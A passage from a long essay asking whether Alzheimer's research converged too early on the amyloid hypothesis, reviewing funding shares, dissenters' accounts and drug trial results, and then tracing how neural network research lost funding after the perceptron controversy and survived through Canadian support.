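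Confidence in the amyloid hypothesis spread to teachers outside the field. Kyle Travaglini, a graduate student at Stanford in 2015, wanted to work on Alzheimer's because his grandmother had it. Two professors told him not to bother, saying that amyloid drugs would work within two or three years, and he wrote his thesis on the lung instead.

### Amyloid's share of the money

Quanta Magazine reports that 48 percent of the Alzheimer's drugs in development between 2002 and 2012 targeted amyloid-beta, as did 65.6 percent of clinical trials. Only 9 percent of the drugs targeted tau, and the rest were meant to protect nerve cells from the effects of the disease, whatever its cause. Amyloid drugs therefore made up about 84 percent of those aimed at a suspected cause. APM Reports, using a different measure, reports that amyloid drugs still made up more than half of those in major studies between 2015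 and 2018.

Tesi gave a much higher estimate, that 90 percent of all spending on Alzheimer's by the NIH, industry and private foundations in 2015 was based on the assumption that reducing amyloid was the way to succeed. He runs a company with a competing product, so his estimate is better read as an expression of frustration than as a reliable figure.

In fiscal year 2021 to 2022, the NIH spent about $1.6 billion, roughly half of its Alzheimer's funding, on projects that mention amyloids. This figure, the one critics quote most often for government spending, comes from the journal *Science* and is cited in Undark's *Why Alzheimer's Scientists Are Re-thinking the Amyloid Hypothesis*.

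Projects that mention amyloid are a much broader group than projects that assume it causes the disease. Plaques are part of the definition of Alzheimer's, so a team studying sleep or blood pressure may use amyloid scans to decide which volunteers have it. Other teams use the plaque-forming mice to test something unrelated to plaques. Ruth Itzhaki, a molecular neurobiologist at the University of Manchester, believes that a herpes virus is a major cause of the disease, and one of her main findings is that amyloid-beta accumulates in the brains of infected mice. A grant for that work would count towards the $1.6 billion, as would a grant to prove the amyloid hypothesis wrong.

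Some applicants also mention amyloid to please reviewers. One researcher told STAT about whispered advice to at least pretend that a proposal was connected to amyloid. Such projects inflate the count, but they are also a sign of the hypothesis's influence.

If $1.6 billion was half of the NIH's Alzheimer's budget in 2021, the NIH spent about the same amount on projects that did not mention amyloid. According to *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, its entire budget for Alzheimer's and other dementias was $530 million in 2008 and $2,398 million in 2019. Research that did not mention amyloid thus had about three times as much money in 2021 as the whole field had in 2008. If the NIH underfunded the alternatives, it did so mainly in the 1990s and 2000s, and the evidence about its grants in those years is mostly testimony.

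### The rival hypotheses

Tau was the strongest rival to amyloid. Tau tangles match patients' symptoms more closely than amyloid plaques do, and the dispute was prominent enough that researchers joked about "tauists" and "BAptists" (from beta-amyloid protein). Even so, between 2002 and 2012, less than a fifth as many drugs in development targeted tau as targeted amyloid.

Supporters of the infection hypothesis think amyloid builds up in response to a microbe. *Infectious hypothesis of Alzheimer disease* describes the hypothesis's share of the NIH's $2.3 billion Alzheimer's budget as negligible. It also points out that very few people in the field are microbiologists or virologists, so there may have been few applications to reject. The NIA has since invited proposals on the subject, and the NIH is paying for a trial of an antiviral drug in 130 patients.

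A third group blames inflammation, arguing that an overactive immune response destroys the connections between nerve cells. There is no total for what this work received, but Tesi's company, INmune Bio, gives some idea of the scale. It started in 2015 with help from a $1 million grant from the Alzheimer's Association, when a single large drug company could spend billions on amyloid.

Ralph Nixon, then at Harvard, suspected the cell's waste disposal system. Around the plaques in patients' brain tissue, he found enzymes that normally stay inside lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste. This suggested that something had gone wrong inside the cells, perhaps before any plaques formed. In 2000 his group reported that related compartments, called endosomes, were swollen in patients' brains and that the swelling began before the plaques appeared. Other researchers blamed cholesterol,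 poor blood flow or mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Figures for how much funding these ideas received are hard to find.

Credible alternatives therefore existed, at least in tau and probably in Nixon's work. But most were vaguer than the amyloid hypothesis and lacked an obvious drug target, which was a fair reason for a company to prefer amyloid in 1995. It became less fair over time, because the alternatives stayed vague partly for lack of the funding needed to make them specific.

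The list may also be less diverse than it looks, because several of these hypotheses propose different triggers for what is assumed to be a single disease. Peter Whitehouse, a neurologist at Case Western Reserve University, thinks Alzheimer's is many conditions related to ageing. If he is right, funders could have divided the money equally among the proposed triggers and still seen the research fail for the same reason.

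### What dissenting researchers say happened

Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists whose ideas lay outside the amyloid hypothesis. They told her of rejected grants and papers, conferences that wouldn't let them speak, and young colleagues who left for safer subjects. She concluded that the hypothesis's supporters, whom her article's headline calls a cabal, sincerely thought amyloid was the quickest route to a drug, and that they were neither organised nor ill-intentioned.

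Itzhaki's case is one of the most detailed. In 2004 she applied to the Alzheimer's Association for a Zenith Fellowship, a grant explicitly open to work that challenges the prevailing orthodoxy. One of the four reviewers gave her scores of 10 out of 10. Another gave her 3 on key criteria, and a third called the role of microbes a fringe topic. The Association left the decision to orthodox reviewers, and she did not get the money.

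Neve, who also reviewed applications for the Association, describes how this could happen routinely. The Association asked the two reviewers of each application to agree on a compromise score. She would give a proposal that had nothing to do with amyloid a 9, and a colleague who believed in amyloid would give it a 1. When money is tight, a proposal with a score near the middle usually isn't funded, so those that divided the reviewers lost to those that both reviewers quite liked.

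Her own NIH grant ran into similar trouble. The official in charge of it advised her to add a "pro-amyloid collaborator", and renewal took three years. The official eventually made an exception and funded the grant even though its score was too low. Private donors with no stake in the question kept her laboratory open in the late 1990s.

These accounts are weak evidence. Begley sought out dissenters, and there is no comparison group of amyloid researchers whose applications also failed. There must have been many, since NIH committees reject most applications. Memories also differ about when Neve left Alzheimer's research. STAT puts it about a decade after her 1987 discovery, while APM Reports says 2008. Nikolaos Robakis of Mount Sinai is sure that good proposals lost out to amyloid, but he concedes that nobody can know why a particular grant was refused. Some critics also had successful careers.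 Robakis has had continuous NIH funding, and George Perry, who says he lost grants over his views, became a dean.

Not every researcher whose work was sidelined felt persecuted. Nixon told Quanta Magazine that the amyloid researchers at Harvard were his friends and simply didn't find his work relevant. But colleagues criticised Christian Behl, a German biochemist, for organising a meeting called "Beyond Amyloid" in 2016.

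The most convincing testimony comes from people who stood to lose by giving it. Khachaturian was criticising a programme he had helped to build. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, one of the hypothesis's leading proponents, told STAT he had no doubt that broader research would have brought more progress. He denied that anyone had set out to block other approaches and blamed the small NIH budget of the time. Paul Aisen, another proponent, also blamed the budget but did not accept that more openness would have helped.

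A field with very little funding is right to concentrate on its leading hypothesis. In the example based on Kitcher's model, where the favourite is twice as likely to be true as its rival, the first two laboratories should both work on the favourite and only the third should take the rival. But the NIA was already funding 15 Alzheimer's research centres in 1990, so the field was well past the point where a small budget could justify such concentration.

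Reviewers' preference for amyloid therefore probably cost the alternatives more money than the evidence justified. The amount is unknown, but researchers could estimate it by adapting Li's comparison of NIH committees to check whether similar proposals did worse when more of the permanent members worked on amyloid.

### Published and private opinion

If dissenters kept quiet to protect their grants, scientists should be more sceptical of the amyloid hypothesis in private than in print. One group of researchers has tried to measure both private and published scepticism.

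In *Amyloid-β in Alzheimer's Disease*, Daly, Houot and colleagues (2020) surveyed published opinion on the amyloid hypothesis. They took a random tenth of the 5,400 papers that cited Hardy and Higgins's 1992 article and dropped those that were not in English, not peer-reviewed or never cited, which left 445. Daly judged that 65 percent of these papers reached conclusions in favour of amyloid as a cause or a drug target, and about 11 percent reached conclusions against it. Of the 110 papers that tested the hypothesis, 98 supported it.

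Daly and colleagues saw no sign of herd behaviour. Most papers that cited Hardy and Higgins's 1992 article did so neutrally, and those that rejected the hypothesis averaged 13.6 citations a year, compared with 7.9 for those that favoured it. This counts against the idea that other scientists ignored published dissent. However, the number of papers that journals turned down cannot be inferred from citations, and researchers working on something else had less reason to cite the 1992 article.

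The group then ran an anonymous international survey, because scientists may not publish everything they think. *A Proposal to Make Biomedical Research into Alzheimer's Disease More Democratic* reports the results. The Alzheimer's Association helped to publicise the survey, and in 2019, 173 researchers answered questions about theories of the disease and possible treatments. Only 22 percent, or about 38 people, held views that the survey team classed as favouring the amyloid hypothesis. Respondents were more optimistic about lifestyle changes and drugs against tau than about drugs against amyloid.

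The drop from 65 percent support in print to 22 percent in private could have more ordinary explanations than hidden dissent. The papers go back to 1992, while the survey took place in the year that Biogen halted its trials of the most promising amyloid drug. The survey was voluntary, and critics of a dominant theory may have been more likely to respond. Someone who thinks amyloid is one cause among several might count as a supporter in one study and not in the other. The team tried to repeat the survey in 2021, but too few people took part.

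The respondents who favoured amyloid also tended to have published more, and they were more often men and more often over 60. A minority that writes more papers will be overrepresented in any sample of papers, even if everyone is honest. Funders and drug companies tend to seek advice from senior scientists with long publication lists, so the hypothesis could have kept most of the clinical trials after losing the support of most researchers. This is only a possibility, because the survey had just 173 respondents, all volunteers.

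### The Lesné paper

Some popular accounts blame the field's narrowness on fraud. In 2006 *Nature* published a study by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota. It reported that a small cluster of amyloid-beta molecules, named Aβ*56, impaired memory. Matthew Schrag, a neurologist at Vanderbilt University, later found signs that someone had tampered with the study's images. *Science* published his concerns in July 2022, and the paper was retracted in 2024.

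The study mattered because it seemed to answer an old objection to the hypothesis, that people with more plaques often do not have worse dementia. Small clusters of amyloid that float free of the plaques could explain the mismatch. *Are current etiological theories of Alzheimer's disease falsifiable?* lists this idea among the revisions that protected the hypothesis from contrary evidence. According to Quanta Magazine, the study persuaded many researchers to keep working on amyloid, although nobody seems to have measured how much funding followed.

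The 2006 paper on Aβ*56 cannot explain how amyloid came to dominate. By then the hypothesis was 14 years old, companies had been testing amyloid drugs in patients for several years, and Neve and Itzhaki had already had the difficulties they describe. Ashe found it devastating that a colleague might have misled her, but she maintained that a retraction would not call the hypothesis into question (Advisory Board, 2022). She has an interest in saying so, but other researchers agreed with her. The genetic evidence does not depend on Aβ*56, and neither did the trials of drugs designed to remove plaques. Most of those trials would probably have gone ahead without the 2006 paper.

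## Whether amyloid was the wrong bet

Critics say that concentrating on amyloid set Alzheimer's research back by years, or even decades. They are right only if amyloid was a poor target and researchers had something better to work on. Most of the evidence on both points comes from drug trials.

### The early failures

Companies tried to lower amyloid in two main ways. Some made drugs that block BACE, an enzyme that helps cut amyloid-beta out of its parent protein. Others made antibodies that attach to amyloid and help the body clear it.

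The BACE drugs all failed. *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline 2020* (Sabbagh, 2020) lists five whose development had effectively ended. Patients on one of them, elenbecestat, had worse side effects than patients on placebo. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* (Guth, 2026) cites a 2014 paper that warned of such harm, because the brain also needs BACE to guide growing nerve fibres and maintain the connections between cells. A BACE drug could lower amyloid and still do harm, so these failures are weak evidence about whether amyloid causes the disease.

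Four antibodies (bapineuzumab, solanezumab, crenezumab and gantenerumab) failed in phase 3, the large trials that normally come before approval. In March 2019 Biogen announced that both phase 3 trials of a fifth, aducanumab, were on course to fail. Seven months later it said one of them had succeeded. According to *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis*, by the engineer David Schneider-Joseph, patients on the drug declined 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo in that trial and 2 percent faster in the other.

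It would have been reasonable to give up on amyloid in March 2019. *A light at the end of the tunnel* reports that the phase 3 trial of another antibody, lecanemab, began that month. Lecanemab had already missed the main goal of its phase 2 trial, which was at least an 80 percent probability that the drug slowed decline by a quarter or more. The result was 64 percent (*Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* describes the design).

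### Two drugs that slowed decline

The phase 3 trial, Clarity AD, gave 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's either lecanemab or a placebo every two weeks for 18 months. The researchers measured decline on the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), an 18-point scale of thinking and everyday functioning on which higher scores are worse. Patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on average and patients on placebo by 1.66, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27 percent. If decline is steady, patients on lecanemab worsened as much in 18 months as patients on placebo did in about 13.

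The main risk is brain swelling. In the Clarity AD trial, it affected 12.5 percent of patients on lecanemab and 1.7 percent of those on placebo, and 2.8 percent of the lecanemab patients had symptoms from it, according to *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer's Disease* (2023).

Eli Lilly (2023) then announced that its own antibody, donanemab, had slowed decline by 35 percent. After a year, 47 percent of the patients on donanemab had not got worse, compared with 29 percent on placebo. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* gives the number of people on donanemab as 860. Donanemab's 35 percent and lecanemab's 27 percent are not strictly comparable, because the donanemab trial measured its main outcome on a different scale, which runs from 0 to 144.

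Guth concludes from the long run of failures that companies should never retry a type of drug that has failed in phase 3. Under that rule, nobody would have run either of these trials. Critics who think the benefit is worthless would not see that as a loss.

### Whether half a point matters

The most pessimistic assessment is *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, published in April 2026 by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The reviewers pooled 17 trials of amyloid antibodies with 20,342 participants and called the drugs' effect on thinking and on the severity of dementia "trivial". Brain swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people on an antibody, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. The reviewers advised researchers to try other mechanisms.

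Many Alzheimer's researchers objected that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or been withdrawn (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The objection is sound for a patient deciding whether to take lecanemab, who needs that drug's own results. The average is more useful for judging the field's bet on amyloid, because companies paid for the failures too. But it doesn't establish whether amyloid causes the disease, since the early antibodies were bad at clearing plaques.

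The Cochrane reviewers also concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to bring meaningful benefits. Another analysis, summarised in epocrates' *Lower amyloid levels after donanemab tied to slower Alzheimer's progression* (2025), sorted 1,582 people from the donanemab trial into ten groups by their lowest amyloid level after treatment. The groups with less amyloid declined more slowly. However, people who started with less amyloid probably reached low levels more easily, and they may already have had milder disease.

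Placebo patients in Clarity AD lost only 1.66 points on the 18-point scale, so even a drug that stopped the disease completely could not have gained more than that. This makes a half-point benefit less negligible than it sounds. Guth cites published thresholds of 1 to 1.5 points for a meaningful difference in mild dementia. To reach them, a drug would have had to prevent 60 to 90 percent of the decline, which is too strict a standard for an 18-month trial.

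It matters more whether the gap between treated and untreated patients keeps widening. Schneider-Joseph points out that if a drug keeps slowing decline by 30 percent, each stage of the disease lasts about 40 percent longer. If it only delays decline by five months, many patients would reasonably refuse the infusions and the risk of brain swelling. Eli Lilly says donanemab's benefit grew over three years, but American Pharmaceutical Review's *Extended Phase III Trial of Alzheimer's Drug Showed Growing Benefit* reports that the comparison was with untreated people from a different study. PharmTech reports a better comparison within the trial, in which people who started donanemab early had a 27 percent lower risk of progressing than those who started late. The benefit probably lasts beyond 18 months, but nobody knows for how long.

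### The case for earlier treatment

Schneider-Joseph, an outsider to the subject who read the literature for six months, thinks the drugs did as well as could be expected. In his account, amyloid builds up for about 15 years before any symptoms. It then worsens the tau tangles that most people develop with age and causes them to spread, and the tangles destroy nerve cells. Once the tangles are spreading, they can continue without amyloid. Removing amyloid from someone who already has symptoms would therefore help only a little. This would also explain why symptoms correlate more closely with tau than with plaques.

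Schneider-Joseph also answers an objection to the hypothesis's weakest step, which is generalizing from a few families with rare mutations to everyone else with the disease. Amyloid first appears in the same brain networks in the inherited and ordinary forms, and tau misfolds into the same shape in both, although it can misfold in at least eight ways in human disease. Such a close match would be a strange coincidence if the two forms were unrelated, so it is good evidence that amyloid plays a similar role in both. It doesn't show what starts the build-up in ordinary patients, and Schneider-Joseph accepts that an infection could.

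Critics reply that lecanemab left almost three quarters of the decline untouched, which suggests that amyloid is at most one cause among several. Guth also complains that researchers blamed every failed trial on its design, its patients or its timing and never reconsidered the hypothesis. The complaint is fair, because researchers could explain any failure by saying that treatment came too late. But Schneider-Joseph has made a testable prediction that a drug acting only on amyloid will slow decline by at least 75 percent in a randomised trial within 12 years. He will consider it refuted if a trial drug clears amyloid safely and thoroughly before symptoms appear but still makes little progress towards that figure.

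So far, trials of early treatment have been inconclusive. For four and a half years, the A4 study gave healthy people with amyloid in their brains either solanezumab or a placebo, and the drug did not help. But solanezumab doesn't clear plaques. The study's leader, Reisa Sperling, concluded that doctors might need to remove amyloid more aggressively (quoted in BioSpace's *Lilly's Alzheimer's Struggles Continue as Preclinical Disease Asset Fails Phase III*).

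Gantenerumab, one of the failed antibodies, had a more encouraging result in people with inherited Alzheimer's mutations. Guth describes a trial extension in which 22 people without symptoms took a high dose for eight years on average. Their risk of progressing towards dementia was about half that of a comparison group from outside the trial. Because the group was so small and there was no randomised control group, the result justifies little beyond running a proper trial.

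Eli Lilly is testing donanemab in people with preclinical Alzheimer's disease. The registry entry, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, lists a target of 2,996 participants and a completion date of November 2027. Better antibodies are also in development. Trontinemab, a version of gantenerumab that crosses more easily from the blood into the brain, cleared amyloid plaques in 92 percent of high-dose participants in an early trial, according to Being Patient's *Alzheimer's Clinical Trials* (2026).

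### How other drugs have fared

If amyloid crowded out something better, drugs aimed at other targets should be doing well now that companies are testing them. Most have failed.

The biggest disappointment was semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. People with diabetes who took drugs of this type had seemed less likely to develop dementia, and Novo Nordisk tested semaglutide in two trials with 3,808 participants. In November 2025, NeurologyLive's *GLP-1 Semaglutide Fails to Outperform Placebo in Phase 3 EVOKE Trial* reported that the drug had improved some biological markers of Alzheimer's without slowing decline. MIMS's *Oral semaglutide provides limited benefit in individuals with early AD* reports that after two years, the difference from placebo on the CDR-SB was 0.08 points in semaglutide's favour in one trial and 0.10 points against it in the other.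 The margins of error exclude a benefit above 0.35 points in the first trial and 0.17 in the second, so the trials would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as lecanemab's.

Pioglitazone, another diabetes drug, failed in a trial of 3,494 people. AL002, an antibody meant to activate the brain's immune cells, reached its target but made no difference to patients. Simufilam, which acts on a protein called filamin A, also failed. Johnson & Johnson ended its trial of the tau antibody posdinemab in November 2025. Guth lists some of these ideas among the published alternatives that companies ignored when they launched the big amyloid trials. A company that had paid attention to those alternatives in 2015 and backed semaglutide would have failed too.

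Diranersen, a tau drug, is the best candidate for a better alternative to targeting amyloid. It reduces the amount of tau that cells make, whereas most earlier tau drugs were meant to remove tau from outside nerve cells. Biogen (2026) tested three dosing schedules in 416 people.

| Drug and dose | Target | Length of trial | Decline prevented (CDR-SB points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lecanemab | Amyloid | 18 months | 0.45 |
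| Semaglutide, first trial | Metabolism and inflammation | 2 years | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Semaglutide, second trial | Metabolism and inflammation | 2 years | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Diranersen, 60 mg every six months | Tau | 18 months | 0.54 |
| Diranersen, 115 mg every six months | Tau | 18 months | 0.28 |
| Diranersen, 115 mg every three months | Tau | 18 months | 0.18 |

The lowest dose of diranersen did slightly better than lecanemab, but only 60 people received it. Biogen had designed the trial to show that higher doses work better, but they appeared to work worse, so the trial missed its main goal. Perhaps the lowest dose already reduces tau as much as is useful, or perhaps the result was due to chance. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, November 2026) reported that the gap for the lowest dose had grown to 1.09 points, or 38 percent, after 96 weeks. By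 then everyone in the study knew they could get the drug, and some of the original placebo group had already received a dose. Diranersen looks promising, but it needs a phase 3 trial.

Success for diranersen would show that companies had neglected a good target, but it would not refute the amyloid hypothesis. If amyloid does its damage through tau, lowering tau should help regardless of what started the process. Even if companies did neglect tau, it isn't clear that more money in 2005 would have produced diranersen sooner. It might have paid for more antibodies like posdinemab instead.

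Guth offers three reasons why drugs with such different targets keep failing. Alzheimer's may be several diseases, the trials may start too late, and 18 months may be too short to detect a benefit. Any of these would be a case of correlated failure. Companies tested rival theories on the same kinds of patients, at the same stage and with similar scales, so one mistake about the patients or the timing could make all the trials fail. Defenders of amyloid who blame late treatment for its failures should accept that it may also explain semaglutide's.

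### What 497 trials were aimed at

Guth also classified 497 phase 2 and phase 3 trials that ended between January 2010 and May 2026. Of these, 153 (31 percent) targeted amyloid, while only 23 targeted tau and 22 targeted inflammation. Guth concludes that the field was less monolithic than its critics often suggest.

The 31 percent figure understates amyloid's lead, however. The total includes 93 trials of drugs that act on the brain's chemical messengers, which can ease symptoms but did not test a rival theory of the cause. Excluding those trials raises amyloid's share to 38 percent. Also excluding the 118 trials in a mixed "other" group, which includes drugs that Guth could not identify from their code names, raises it to 53 percent. Some of the "other" trials did test real alternatives, so the true share is probably between 38 and 53 percent.

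Counting trials also gives a small pilot study the same weight as a trial of 2,000 people. Guth tries to correct for this by examining the 12 largest trials, 11 of which targeted amyloid. But the list omits Clarity AD and the two semaglutide trials, which were all large enough to be included. Amyloid did dominate the large trials, but by less than 11 to 1.

The share of trials and the share of grants reflect different people's decisions. *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* (Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong, 2014) found that drug companies sponsored 78 percent of Alzheimer's trials between 2002 and 2012, so the 31 percent mostly reflects companies' choices. The government figure, roughly half of NIH Alzheimer's money, counts dollars instead of trials and includes any project that mentions amyloid. The gap therefore doesn't show that the government favored amyloid more than companies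 did.

The comparison affects who deserves the blame. Companies, not NIH panels, chose to run five large trials of BACE drugs with their own money, although they took advice from many of the same academics. Changing how the NIH reviews grants would not by itself have prevented the most expensive failures.

### A broader pipeline

Amyloid's share of drug development has since fallen. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) counts 158 drugs in 192 trials at the start of 2026. UNLV (2026), where the count's lead author works, reports that 18 percent of the drugs targeted amyloid, down from a third in 2016. The share aimed at inflammation or the immune system rose from 6 to 18 percent.

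Amyloid lost almost half its share in ten years, even as regulators approved the first drugs based on it, whereas under lock-in the leader's advantage should only grow. Repeated failure evidently made amyloid less attractive. The growth of the NIH's Alzheimer's budget must have contributed to the decline in its share as well, because a field with more money can add new approaches without cutting old ones.

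Many promising targets still get little attention. *Beyond the streetlight* examined 271 targets of drugs that had reached Alzheimer's trials and compared them with a ranking of how strongly each gene is linked to the disease. Among the top-ranked targets, the amyloid precursor protein had attracted 36 drugs and tau 17, while none of the others had more than four. Developers had still chosen top-ranked targets far more often than chance would predict, so the evidence did influence investment.

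Private donors have funded some of the newer approaches. The Alzheimer's Association, the charity whose reviewers turned down Ruth Itzhaki's work on viruses in 2004, now funds high-risk approaches through a programme called Part the Cloud. It has given more than $90 million to 83 projects, including work on inflammation and metabolism. The average is a little over $1 million per project, which can help an idea reach an early trial but is far too little for a phase 3 trial with thousands of patients. A large company or a government still has to fund that stage, so the programme can widen the choice of ideas but can't decide which ones get a full test.

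### The four tests applied to amyloid

Tau was a credible alternative to amyloid. Serious researchers worked on it throughout, and the better drug results for tau in 2026 make their interest look justified.

Tau was also underfunded, at least in drug development, where Guth counted less than a sixth as many trials for tau as for amyloid. There is little evidence beyond testimony that the same was true of government grants.

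The genetic evidence justified putting amyloid first, and it still does. It did not justify so large a lead, especially after the first big trials failed. Reviewers were turning down the alternatives although they had not lost a fair test. Funders' habits probably explain part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much, and we cannot fully decide whether funding or the evidence held the alternatives back.

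No alternative to amyloid has yet proved a better target. Lecanemab and donanemab are the only drugs shown in phase 3 to slow Alzheimer's, though *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why* (Cassella, 2026) quotes the neurologist Cath Mummery as saying that researchers had "really hoped for" a bigger effect. The alternatives have had less time and money, so one could still prove better, and diranersen is the most likely to do so.

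Alzheimer's research therefore probably did converge prematurely, but no one has proven that this delayed progress by years. Amyloid was a reasonable first bet, but the field invested too much in it. If Eli Lilly's prevention trial succeeds, the biggest mistake will have been treating patients too late. More money for rival theories would not have corrected that, because their supporters also tested drugs on patients who already had symptoms.

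## How neural network research lost its funding and survived

Artificial neural networks were a minority approach that proved better than the dominant one, something no rival to the amyloid hypothesis has done so far. Computer scientists largely gave up on neural networks around 1970 and again in the 1990s, but almost every prominent AI system now uses them.

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Researchers train it by showing it examples and using a procedure that adjusts the connections whenever the output is wrong. For decades, the main rival to neural networks was symbolic AI, in which programmers instead write explicit rules for manipulating symbols, such as words or chess pieces.

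### What Minsky and Papert proved

The best-known early network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. In its basic form, a set of fixed detectors each responded to part of an image. The machine multiplied each detector's signal by an adjustable weight and added up the results. If the total exceeded a threshold, the output was yes. Rosenblatt claimed, correctly, that training would find suitable weights in a finite number of steps whenever such weights existed. He also made much bolder claims in public, which irritated supporters of symbolic AI. His chief critic was Marvin Minsky of MIT, a former schoolmate whose early work the same Navy office had helped to fund, according to Communications of the ACM.

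In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could and could not compute. The simplest example of something a single unit can't do is take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and fire only if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t. It must stay silent when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1. Training therefore can't find weights and a threshold that work in all four cases.

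Minsky and Papert proved more general limits. A perceptron can determine whether the number of active points in an image is odd or even only if at least one of its detectors covers the whole image. It can determine whether a figure is in one piece only if it has detectors that cover more and more points as the image grows.

A middle layer of units solves the two-input problem. One unit detects "at least one", another detects "both", and the output fires when the first is active and the second is not. But nobody had a good way to train the middle layer. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such machines was "sterile", and they called for research to settle the question. Many readers still took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end.

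### Whether the book or the funders caused the decline

In the Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert compares the usual history, in which the book ended neural network research, to a fairy tale, and the dates support him. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) that people treated the book as the end of the field because symbolic AI was establishing itself at the time, with its own authorities and its own system for allocating resources. Much of his evidence appears in his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), for which he interviewed researchers and former Navy officials.

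Two of the three main American groups had already left the field when the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute lost the funding for its network, Minos, in 1966 and switched to robotics. The machines had not worked well. In one test, researchers trained Minos on 75 slides of military map symbols, and it was still making about five errors per pass after 75 passes, when a projector fault ended the training. It would have done worse on new slides.

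Minsky's criticisms did contribute before 1969, because he had been arguing with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s. He and Papert also wanted to influence where the money went. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers had been trying to get money for bigger machines, and Papert acknowledged in 1988 that he and Minsky were driven partly by seeing funds "dissipated" on projects he considered misguided. This motive is a reason for caution about their untested judgement on machines with more layers, though it doesn't affect the validity of their theorems.

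By then most of the money was going to symbolic AI. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided about 75 percent of American AI funding for ten years from 1964. On the measure applied to the wheat funders, that share alone gives a score of at least 0.56. ARPA gave most of its support to a few centres where symbolic AI dominated, chiefly MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that the Navy could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA also paid for computers, which were scarce. The Minos group did not get a digital computer for simulations until June 1964, late in its project.

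Rosenblatt had other disadvantages with military funders. He never received a security clearance, because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War. He offered few applications, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required research to have direct military relevance. Accounts differ on how much funding he lost. Richard O'Brien, a colleague at Cornell University, said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had recently received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, far more than Denicoff's figures suggest. Rosenblatt was also running projects on memory in rats and on astronomy, which may explain part of the difference. He died in a boating accident in 1971. Later in the decade, a Cornell student saw one of his experimental machines gathering dust in a barn, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

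More money might not have saved the perceptron. Denicoff told Olazaran that it was "too easy" to assume it would have, and another former Navy official, Marshall Yovits, thought a large machine would have been pointless. Both had been involved in the Navy's decisions, so they are not neutral, but a bigger machine with one trainable layer would have had the same limits. The field lacked a way to train the middle layer. Looking for one would have cost little, but it would have required researchers, and most of them had moved to areas with grants.

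Olazaran's conclusions deserve more caution than his interviews. He starts from the principle that a theory's technical superiority results from the end of a controversy and so can't cause it, which rules out neural networks having lost on the evidence. His own material suggests that evidence mattered a great deal. Neural network machines were already disappointing by the mid-1960s, while ARPA was building up their rival. The book then discouraged most of the people who might have returned to the field.

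### The survivors and the second decline

A small number of researchers continued to work on neural networks through the 1970s, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Stephen Grossberg in the United States. Many of them moved closer to neuroscience or psychology, where a model of the brain was valuable even if it had no practical use. European research was relatively strong. A 1973 review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council gave brain modelling as much attention as symbolic AI. Neural network research therefore survived partly because other countries and disciplines had their own money and reviewers.

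In 1979 Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson organised a small meeting in California for people who didn't know they were doing similar work. Some of them formed a group that published two influential volumes in 1986 and popularised back-propagation, the training method the perceptron had lacked. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton explains it by comparing it with the cruder method of changing one weight slightly, measuring whether the network improves, and keeping the change if it does. A network with a million weights would need a million such measurements to try each weight once. Back-propagation compares the output with the correct answer and works backwards through the layers, calculating the effect of all the weights at once.

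The revival did not last. By Hinton's account, other machine learning methods worked better in the 1990s on the modest datasets then available, and neural networks were "wiped out again". They kept some practical uses, such as Yann LeCun's handwriting recognition at Bell Labs, but according to the University of Toronto, few people thought the technique would work on photographs of three-dimensional scenes. By the early 2000s, people who still worked on neural networks sometimes avoided the term in journal submissions.

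### The Canadian programme

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly publicly funded body that supports groups of researchers at different universities, had backed Hinton since 1987. He told CIFAR that he moved to Canada that year partly because it had offered him a fellowship. In 2004 he and colleagues asked it to fund a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception.

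About fifteen scientists came to the meeting where the group made its case. Mel Silverman, a physician by training who recommended programmes to CIFAR, liked the group's ambition and noticed that the others fell silent when Hinton spoke. CIFAR reportedly agreed to spend about $10 million over ten years. A panel of computer scientists would probably have refused, since most computer scientists thought the approach was hopeless.

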